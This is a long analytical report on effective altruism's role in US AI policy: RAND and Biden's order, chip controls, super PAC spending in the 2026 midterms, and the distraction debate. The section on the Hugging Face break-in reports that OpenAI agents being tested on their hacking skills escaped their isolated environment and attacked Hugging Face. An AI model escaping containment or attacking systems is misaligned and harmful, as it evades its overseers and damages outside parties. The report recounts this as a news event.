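Most of the public evidence on RAND's role appears in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in September 2024. In it, Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, wrote that days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Citing a December 2023 Politico investigation, Cruz added that RAND's senior information scientist and others there had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4.

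According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described a more modest role, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a recommendation to people writing an order may well come as suggested wording. The remaining dispute is over how much wording RAND supplied and how much of it the White House kept. Comparing RAND's drafts with the final text would answer both questions, and Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail.

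Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The first four can be set beside the reporting duties:

| Alstott's recommendation | Reporting duties in the order |
|---|---|
| Report large clusters, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Report each large cluster's location and computing power |
| Require companies to secure models, perhaps those above 10²⁶ operations | Report what security measures exist, for models above 10²⁶ operations |
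| Have independent assessors test models, and hold back unsafe ones | Report the results of the company's own tests |
| Protect companies that share safety problems with one another and the government | No equivalent |

The other two recommendations, on screening synthetic DNA orders, fall outside the reporting duties. Cruz's claim is therefore too strong. The executive order covered several of Alstott's subjects but left out the independent assessment, which would have constrained companies most.

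The matching figure of 10²⁶ is better evidence for Cruz's claim. Alstott gave it to the Senate on 19 September and Biden signed the order on 30 October, so Alstott and the White House probably didn't arrive at it separately. But Alstott may not have been its source. RAND was in contact with the White House while officials were preparing the order, and the figure could have come from either side or from other experts advising both.

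The letter is less reliable where Cruz moves from RAND's role to its motives. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He presented Section 4 as a plan to control speech, although the tests it named were mainly about weapons, hacking and self-copying. He also wrote that officials could now monitor every company even considering an AI model, but BIS expected to hear from at most 15.

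However the work was divided, giving advice, writing text and making the decision carry different amounts of power. Advice can be entirely public. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published its comments on the proposed rule, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, which asked for a way for individual employees and outsiders to report voluntarily. Anyone who disagreed could also send in comments. Someone who writes a draft has more influence, because busy officials tend to keep wording that nobody objects to, and the public usually can't see who suggested it. Biden and his staff still made the decision, and they turned down the strictest part of what Alstott wanted.

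Drawing the line there is difficult because some people had worked on both sides of it. Alstott, like Matheny, had held White House posts before joining RAND, and Buchanan had gone to the White House from CSET. If EA-linked donors shaped the order, they may have done so less through RAND's drafts than by building the small group of experts the government hired from.

### Chip export controls

Critics also credit that group of experts with the Biden administration's 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argued that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. It noted that senior White House figures, while at CSET or after leaving it, had written and spoken at length about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

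Those earlier writings are good evidence that the officials already believed in the policy when they took office, but much weaker evidence that CSET directed it. As with the senators who took on fellows, the interest in chips may have come first, and national security officials had their own reasons for wanting the restrictions. BIS was still giving those reasons under Trump. The agency described chip controls as critical for limiting weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

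People worried about catastrophic risk had a partly different reason to focus on chips. Training a very capable model takes thousands of them, and officials can count and track chips far more easily than software. A country that controls the supply can influence who is able to build a dangerous system. Alstott therefore treated hardware as the first stage of oversight in his testimony.

The two groups could therefore support the same rule for a while and still want different things from it. An official who wants to stay ahead of China has little reason to slow American companies. A researcher who fears losing control of AI might want every developer to slow down, and might worry that open rivalry with China will make both sides careless. If Open Philanthropy's grantees did bring about the chip controls, their policy directly serves technological superiority, which Open Philanthropy thought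 officials cared too much about, and may also improve safety.

Events after Biden left office suggest that the controls on China did not depend on EA-linked advisers. In January 2025, his administration had issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip sales to most of the world. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it also restricted exports of the parameters of powerful models, using a computation threshold as the 2023 order had. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which BIS said would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reported that the older controls on China remained in force at that point.

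The Washington Examiner blurs this difference when it reports that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", since he rescinded the Diffusion Rule and not the 2022 controls. His administration has since struggled to agree on a replacement. It withdrew a planned one in March 2026, and a former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views inside the government about AI dominance and national security (Freifeld, 2026).

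### After the order's revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, when the reporting rule was still a proposal. The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but left the Defense Production Act in place, so BIS could in principle have issued a final rule. The department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily. That may mean very little, since agencies often leave dormant proposals on such lists.

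The AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up to help carry out its work under the order, lasted longer than the rule. It was to study advanced models and develop guidance on testing them, but its staffing soon became part of the argument about EA. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* objected that the institute was fast-tracking the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who, it wrote, "predicts a '50/50' chance of AI wiping out humanity". A post reproduced in the article gives his estimate as a 50% chance of doom once AI reaches human level, which is still alarming but is a different claim. Christiano had also helped invent a widely used method for training models on human feedback, so the institute had an ordinary technical reason to want him.

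In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". But the centre stayed within NIST and kept working with companies on voluntary testing.

A year later the administration partly returned to overseeing new models. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called this a notable departure from the president's deregulatory approach and linked it to reports that the White House and industry were trying to restrict access to models able to find serious software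 flaws on their own. Biden had named that danger in his 2023 order, but by 2026 officials could point to models that were finding such flaws, which probably did more to change the policy than any think tank's draft.

The new order does much less than Alstott proposed. Developers can decline to take part, and under one clause nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. CAISI's role is also small. The order doesn't name the centre, and officials need only consult its parent agency, NIST, acting for the Commerce Department. Lawfare doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model that might arrive in a 90-day window, compared with 30 days in the order. It cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months.

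The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for setting the standard, which is based on a model's skill at cyber operations instead of the computation used to train it. Cyber skill is more closely tied to the danger that worries officials. But under Biden's order, anyone who knew a model's parameter count and number of training tokens could work out whether it was covered. Outsiders can no longer do this because the tests are classified.

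## Lobbying, election money and the Trump administration's attack

Until late 2023, EA-linked money reached Congress mostly through think tanks and fellowships, whose staff could advise on a bill without asking anyone to vote for it. Then two non-profits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, registered their first lobbyists. Politico reported in February 2024 that each spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a fund backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

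The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to require permits for high-risk systems, make developers liable for severe harms and let regulators pause AI projects in an emergency. This plan was close to the licensing Alstott had proposed and much stricter than Biden's reporting rules.

The five large technology companies whose 2022 lobbying Lazzaro added up spent about $17 million a quarter, roughly a hundred times what the two non-profits spent together. OpenAI, which lobbies on fewer subjects besides AI than those companies do, reported $260,000 for all of 2023, not much more than the two non-profits spent in three months. In 2024 it reported $1.76 million.

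The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025. The Center for AI Safety survived. Its lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). Democratic state senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### Two networks for the midterms

Much larger sums went into the congressional midterm elections of November 2026. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network that backs candidates who want light regulation and a single set of federal AI rules to override state laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are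 also among its largest donors. A news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted also lists as donors the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, co-founded the network, which supports candidates from both parties who favour stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that its known donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* (Hindustan Times) reported that several Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in a single quarter. Some of these people have close ties to effective altruism, but this report doesn't class Public First as EA-linked, because nobody outside the network knows who supplies most of its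 money.

The donors are hard to identify because each network combines two kinds of organisation. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, provided it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A non-profit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code doesn't have to name its donors publicly, but election work can't be its primary activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that election work must account for less than half of its spending.

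A donor who wants to stay out of the filings can therefore give to the non-profit, which passes the money to a super PAC. The super PAC then reports the non-profit as its donor. For example, the Campaign Finance Dashboard, an anonymous site that draws on federal filings, lists $2.65 million from Public First Action, the non-profit that heads the Public First network, as the largest gift to one of the network's super PACs. Voters can't look up the people who funded that gift. The site also lists $100,000 from Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, who gave under his own name.

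Leading the Future has a similar non-profit, Build American AI, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter and tracker by the writer Molly White. Both networks use an established method. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that studies campaign finance, found that non-profits and shell companies with undisclosed donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024.

Super PACs have to report election spending within a day or two but can report donations weeks or months later, so voters may see an advertisement before they can find out who paid for it. In June 2026, for example, Citation Needed had records of Public First's super PACs spending $23.3 million but raising only $12.9 million.

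### Anthropic's restricted gift

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Most news outlets described the gift as money for candidates, as Bloomberg did in Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with a law that bans political contributions by government contractors. In July Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to elect a candidate at any level.

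The restriction still leaves a lot of room for election spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can put nearly $40 million from other donors into elections and still keep election spending below half of its total. Education can also look much like campaigning. In an advertisement in New Jersey, the group said that the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to phone him. Because the advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote, it may not have counted as political activity under the tax rules.

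Public First said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, a quarter of it from Anthropic and another $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer had earlier suggested that the group might turn out to be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money.

### What the money achieved

The networks' records in the midterms, mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, were as follows:

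| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | more than $8.1 million against him | about $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Stan reported that White's tracker showed $79 million of spending by AI super PACs. That is about $38 million less than the two totals in the table combined. White's figure covers only super PACs in House and Senate races, while a network's own total can include state campaigns and its non-profit's advertising.

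The two networks spent by far the most on Bores's primary. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and a co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, sought the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress in June. Sledge counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks across all primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. He came second to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation.

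The spending may have hurt the side that won. Public First's organisers attributed their late fundraising surge to anger at spending against pro-regulation candidates. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected, and in October Conway said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

Public First had done better in North Carolina in March. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that one of its super PACs spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger in the Democratic primary.

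By autumn both networks were mostly avoiding close races. Sledge calculated on 29 October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future's Republican arm also spent more than $500,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

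In the table, 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's. This mostly reflects where each network spent its money, since many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at competitive races and found that the side crypto and AI super PACs supported had lost nine of the first twelve called. But her count combines the two industries, and the crypto industry's main super PAC spent more than both AI networks together.

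It was also a strong election for Democrats, and many voters were angry about data centres, so AI money alone can't explain the losses. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, including some who wanted stricter rules.

The winning candidates Public First backed included Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Rutinel helped pass Colorado's 2024 AI law, which mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems. By backing Rutinel, a network set up to support stronger AI safeguards helped elect a legislator known for his work on a present-day harm.

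The network didn't campaign mainly on catastrophe either. Birnbaum reported that its early advertisements promoted Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety and her Republican colleague Pete Ricketts's support for chip export controls. Public First presumably chose subjects that would appeal to Republican voters, so the advertisements are weak evidence of what its donors care about most.

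Not all the winning candidates Leading the Future backed share its views. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. The network has an easier task in Congress, where it can succeed by blocking legislation. Its spokesman pointed out that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### A warning about where the money goes

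Public First may soon have much more to spend. Employees of the leading AI companies expect to become rich when their companies go public, and many of them worry about AI safety. In *The Flood*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht warned that their money could do harm if it all went to the few advocacy groups ready to receive it.

Leicht's main example was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have written the strictest state rules on frontier models into federal law and funded CAISI, in return for overriding many state AI laws. He thought a group concerned with safety might reasonably have been torn over the offer. But the main groups rejected it outright, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements left out the bill's safety provisions and linked the loss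 of state laws to murders and school shootings.

Leicht understood that the groups expected a better bargain later, and that many of their allies, such as labour unions and child safety campaigners, would never have accepted this one. But he worried that politicians who cared about safety and disagreed with the groups on something else, such as copyright or privacy, would learn that proposing a compromise could get them attacked. He wanted donors to fund a wider range of organisations that could try different strategies. He admitted that he liked the bill, which probably made him see the campaign against it as more damaging.

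The field has already widened a little. A group called Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Flint and a California Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, and both lost. Leicht also predicted that concentrated, visible money would provoke opponents. An attack did follow later in 2026, although it had more to do with calls to slow AI down than with campaign spending. His remedy might not prevent another attack, because opponents who already describe separate think tanks as fronts for the same donors would probably say the same of any new ones.

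### From the Hugging Face break-in to the memo

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, described the political response in an investigation hostile to effective altruism. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face explained the break-in, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited it as his reason for introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act later that day. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading US AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to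 slow the development of automated AI research.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their investigation of the break-in on 26 August. About two weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". Twenty-seven members of Congress reposted him, and within two days he had appeared on several television networks. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that urged the companies and the government to work together to limit the speed of development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours.

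Trump responded on 14 September by telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that his administration then attacked effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who previously ran the administration's AI policy, said EA-linked organisations belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules damaging to American competitiveness. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described such posts as part of an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

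The memo that named the Amodeis began circulating in the White House the following week. It was not official policy, as it had been written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. According to Curi and Caputo, the adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" among the movement's supposed causes, but did not tie any of them directly to Dario Amodei.

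The memo exaggerates beliefs that some effective altruists do hold. Singer argued that a stranger's distance makes no moral difference, longtermists give moral weight to future people, and some people in the movement worry about shrimp. But caring about foreigners as much as citizens does not mean preferring them, and Singer asks people in his essay to give up comforts, not to neglect their families. The memo also says little about whether advanced AI is dangerous, which doesn't depend on the other beliefs of the people warning about it.

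The administration's dispute with Anthropic began before the break-in. Earlier in 2026, Trump had barred federal agencies from using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared it a supply-chain risk, which led Anthropic to sue. Amodei was therefore already a convenient target before he wrote his essay, and Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's allies saw him as an easy one because of both his politics and his focus on safety.

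The movement also had critics outside the administration. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer and a Trump ally, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". In the autumn, the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

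### Was the campaign coordinated?

The Stanford Review accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to use the break-in, the letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Most of its evidence concerns money and personal ties. Encode AI, one of two non-profits that helped organise the letter, had received money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Page Hedley, a leader of the other non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, had worked for an EA-linked grantmaker. Several people at METR and Redwood had EA Forum accounts, had worked at organisations that Coefficient Giving funded, or had dated or married others in the movement.

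These links are common in a small field, and some are weak. For example, anyone can open an EA Forum account. The newspaper also said Public First was "primarily" funded by Anthropic, but the company had supplied only a quarter of the money raised by the end of June, and its gifts couldn't go to the super PAC the article was discussing. The Review pointed out that Anthropic ranked high among the donors to Lieu and Obernolte. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates, and such rankings normally combine donations from employees and company-sponsored committees.

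The same method would implicate the Review itself, because Sacks and Lonsdale both worked on it as students. Sacks now leads the criticism of EA, and Lonsdale helped fund Leading the Future. These connections don't show that either of them had anything to do with the article.

There is better evidence of planning behind Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI risk. Coxon had clearly arranged his announcement with the newspaper, and some campaigners quite likely knew it was coming. People who resign in protest often plan their announcements this way. The timing doesn't show that anyone told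 him to resign, or that the same people planned the letter and Amodei's essay.

The theory of a single plan would also have to explain why so many people outside the movement took part. OpenAI's own agents caused the break-in, and OpenAI published a technical report on it the same day as METR and Redwood. The letter's signatories worked at competing companies, and Altman and Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, are his rivals and had no obvious reason to follow an EA plan. A simpler explanation is that an alarming event gave people who already agreed a chance to act, and that some of them helped each other. To show more than that, the Review would have needed evidence such as messages or a shared schedule. The Review conceded that the slowdown these people wanted might well reduce existential risk.

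Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* makes a broader accusation. The conservative advocacy group published it before the July break-in, so it can't be evidence about those events. It describes a network of EA donors and people connected to Anthropic that pays for Democratic causes and AI regulation. The $43 billion in the title consists of:

- $5.9 billion that the donors have already spent
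- $37.8 billion that they have promised, or about 86% of the total.

Much of the promised money appears to depend on Anthropic's co-founders selling shares and keeping their pledges to give away 80% of their wealth. The amount will change with the company's share price, and nobody yet knows which causes will receive the money.

Some of the money already spent went to causes other than AI and politics. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which has given very large sums to global health. The group also counted $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of them to Democrats. Moskovitz gave $135 million of that, or 22%. The named donors also include Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who have many reasons to support Democrats besides AI policy. The figures show that the donors are wealthy and overwhelmingly favour one party,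 which Republicans can fairly worry about. But donors can support the same party, or even fund the same think tank, without planning anything together.

### The movement's reply

Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, attributed some of the criticism to honest misunderstanding. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," he told AFP in November 2026 (via Khaleej Times). He said the movement could explain itself better and saw the attention as a chance to do so. He also said effective altruism is not the same thing as AI safety. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

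The lack of a leader makes it harder to attribute a plan to effective altruists in general, but it doesn't directly answer the Stanford Review's accusation, because people in a leaderless movement can still coordinate. Brandes, the geneticist, readily credited the movement with influence, saying that nobody would take AI safety seriously without its early work.

### How this attack differs from the distraction argument

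Critics who make the distraction argument also think effective altruists have too much influence over AI policy, but mostly because these critics want the government to do more about present-day harms. The administration wants fewer rules on AI overall. In March 2026 it published a policy framework for Congress that covered child protection and copyright but left out algorithmic bias, transparency and the privacy of adults, according to Smith (2026) in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*. Three months earlier, Sacks, one of the framework's main architects, had attacked state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" as "ideological meddling".

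Sacks would therefore remove or block many of the protections that AI ethics researchers want, as well as the rules on advanced AI that safety researchers want. Nolan and Forlini interpreted the attack on effective altruism as a way to discredit worry about AI risk before it led to legislation. If the attack succeeded, lawmakers might spend less time on catastrophic risk, but the administration regards bias rules as meddling and would be unlikely to spend that time on bias.

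## The argument that catastrophic risk distracts from present-day harms

The editors of the journal *Nature* made the distraction argument in June 2023, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) and called their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

The argument has three premises, though critics rarely state all of them:

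1. Scarcity: the public, funders and lawmakers have only so much attention and money for AI.
2. Displacement: catastrophic risk takes a share of both that would otherwise go to present-day harms.
3. Speculation: catastrophic risk doesn't deserve that share, because the case for it is speculative and AI is already hurting people.

The scarcity and displacement premises show only that time or money moves from one set of problems to another, which may be sensible. A hospital is right to move nurses from patients with sprained ankles to a patient having a heart attack. Critics also need the speculation premise, or a substitute, to show that moving resources away from present-day harms is a mistake.

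Displacement is the hardest premise to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a Senate committee plans to spend 60 hours on AI, all on present-day harms. Warnings about extinction then lead it to spend 100 hours instead, including 30 on catastrophe. The share for present-day harms falls from 100% to 70%, but the time rises from 60 hours to 70. If the committee had kept to 60 hours and still given 30 to catastrophe, the time for present-day harms would have fallen by half. The share falls in both cases, so a critic who points only to the share hasn't shown that present-day harms received less time.

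Critics also disagree about what the focus on catastrophic risk displaces. Some say it takes public attention away from present-day harms, and others say it takes away money and researchers. Some worry that it uses up Congress's time, or expect Congress to write rules that don't address the harms people suffer now.

### Public attention

*Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a 2024 essay on the blog of the medical journal BMJ, argues that catastrophe "sells too well". Misinformation and privacy hazards, it says, look inconsequential next to human annihilation even when they do real damage. It adds that people who warn of doom often appeal to effective altruism and longtermism. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, made a similar complaint about the movement in January 2024, telling VentureBeat that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other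 risk logically "pales into insignificance".

The claim that catastrophic risk distracts from present-day harms is a prediction about how people think, and surveys can test it. It may be wrong, because someone who starts worrying about AI for one reason may come to worry about it for others.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, was more concerned that people would overlook the companies that control AI. She had organised Google employees against a military drone contract before leaving the company in 2019. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, resigned from Google to warn that AI could destroy humanity. Whittaker told Fast Company, in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, that such warnings distracted from "what's real on the ground", particularly the handful of corporations that decide what the technology does and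 whom it serves. More research on biased hiring tools would not address her concern if those corporations kept the same power.

Hinton told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired her and Google says she resigned. Whittaker replied that AI's current harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She thought Hinton meant that those harms were not existential to him.

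Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, has used "existential" in much the same way. She told Strickland, in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, that the "x-risk" she worries about is being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She included both autonomous weapons and slower deaths among people whom AI systems shut out of health care, housing and work.

This is a fair answer to someone who ranks other people's suffering below his own fears. It also changes the subject, because humanity can recover from an injustice that kills individuals but not from extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, most of them academic philosophers, criticises Buolamwini for moving between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them. The paper also describes people who warn of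 catastrophe as just as careless with terms such as "extreme" and "existential".

### Money and researchers

Gebru had made a more serious charge than distraction in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* (Gebru, 2022), an essay for *Wired*. She argued that the movement's influence on the research agenda was creating a race to develop harmful AI. She later developed the point with the philosopher Émile Torres. According to DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace the drive to build AI with general abilities to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that its proponents use the language of "safety" while their systems harm marginalised groups. If she is right about the race, moving effective altruist funding to another cause would help even if none of it went to AI ethics.

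In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the more common complaint, which is about resources. They worry that some immediate dangers, such as AI systems that manipulate users' emotions, get neglected when much of the money for making AI behave as intended goes to existential risk.

The claim that AI safety takes resources from work on present-day harms is weak when applied to money. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation chooses causes by comparing the good done per dollar, so money it didn't spend on AI safety would more likely have gone to malaria or pandemics than to studies of biased hiring tools. The claim is stronger when applied to people, because a computer science student who joins a safety lab might well have worked on fairness instead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico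 that the movement was smart to reach students early, since such views "get locked in place for a long time".

Funding for one cause can also hurt a rival cause without reducing its budget, because a difference in strength between the two sides can matter a great deal in Congress. In late September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this loose alliance was no match for Open Philanthropy's network, whose members she called "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology".

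### One chance in Congress

Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress had proved that it had a very short attention span for technology. He told Politico there was a sense that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying ...", and asked what people should do if they had only one shot.

Suppose Congress will pass one substantial AI law in a decade. Every disputed clause can lose the bill votes. A senator who would accept safety tests for frontier models might oppose a bill that also lets rejected job applicants sue. The sponsors drop one part to save the other, and they are more likely to keep the part that their own staff understand and can defend. Once the law passes, most members feel that they have dealt with AI. The people whose clause the sponsors dropped may have to wait years for another chance.

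This argument depends on far fewer assumptions than the other versions. It can hold even if the public still cares about bias, donors take money from no one, and catastrophic risk isn't speculative, since someone who takes the risk seriously could still be alarmed to see it use up the only opportunity. Buolamwini came close to this position in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, reposted by AIPressRoom. She wrote that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention", but that she was not opposed to preventing fatal AI systems. She suggested that governments ban lethal autonomous weapons and that companies afraid of ending humanity not release the tools they feared.

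If Congress gets only one chance to act, its choice of subject matters a great deal, but the single chance doesn't favour either side. Swoboda and colleagues, discussing a different objection, point out that if a superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Somebody who believes that has good reason to want Congress to act on that risk first. A late law against biased hiring would still protect future applicants, though not those already rejected, whereas a law to prevent extinction would protect nobody if it came too late.

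Congress's record since 2023 supports only part of the prediction. Members kept paying attention to AI, proposing chip rules in 2025 and new bills on dangerous AI in July 2026. But introducing a bill takes far less time and agreement than passing one, so Congress could still write one broad AI law and then lose interest. Catastrophic risk has not used up the opportunity to legislate so far, at least in the form critics feared in 2023, because neither licensing plan became law.

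Congress also often combines unrelated measures in a single bill, and two groups may get their measures passed together when neither could alone. Venkatasubramanian's argument is weaker when each group brings votes the other needs than when each group's demands lose votes for the other's.

### Rules of the wrong design

Raji's main fear was that Congress would adopt the wrong policies. She told Politico that the network's focus was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and would produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Her example was licensing, which she expected to entrench the biggest AI companies. Critics writing in Scientific American similarly accused company labs of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

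Biden's reporting threshold shows how a rule aimed at catastrophic risk could miss present-day harms. A program that ranks job applications can discriminate after a tiny fraction of the training that made a general-purpose model reportable, so even perfect enforcement of the threshold would not have caught it. Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be as disruptive.

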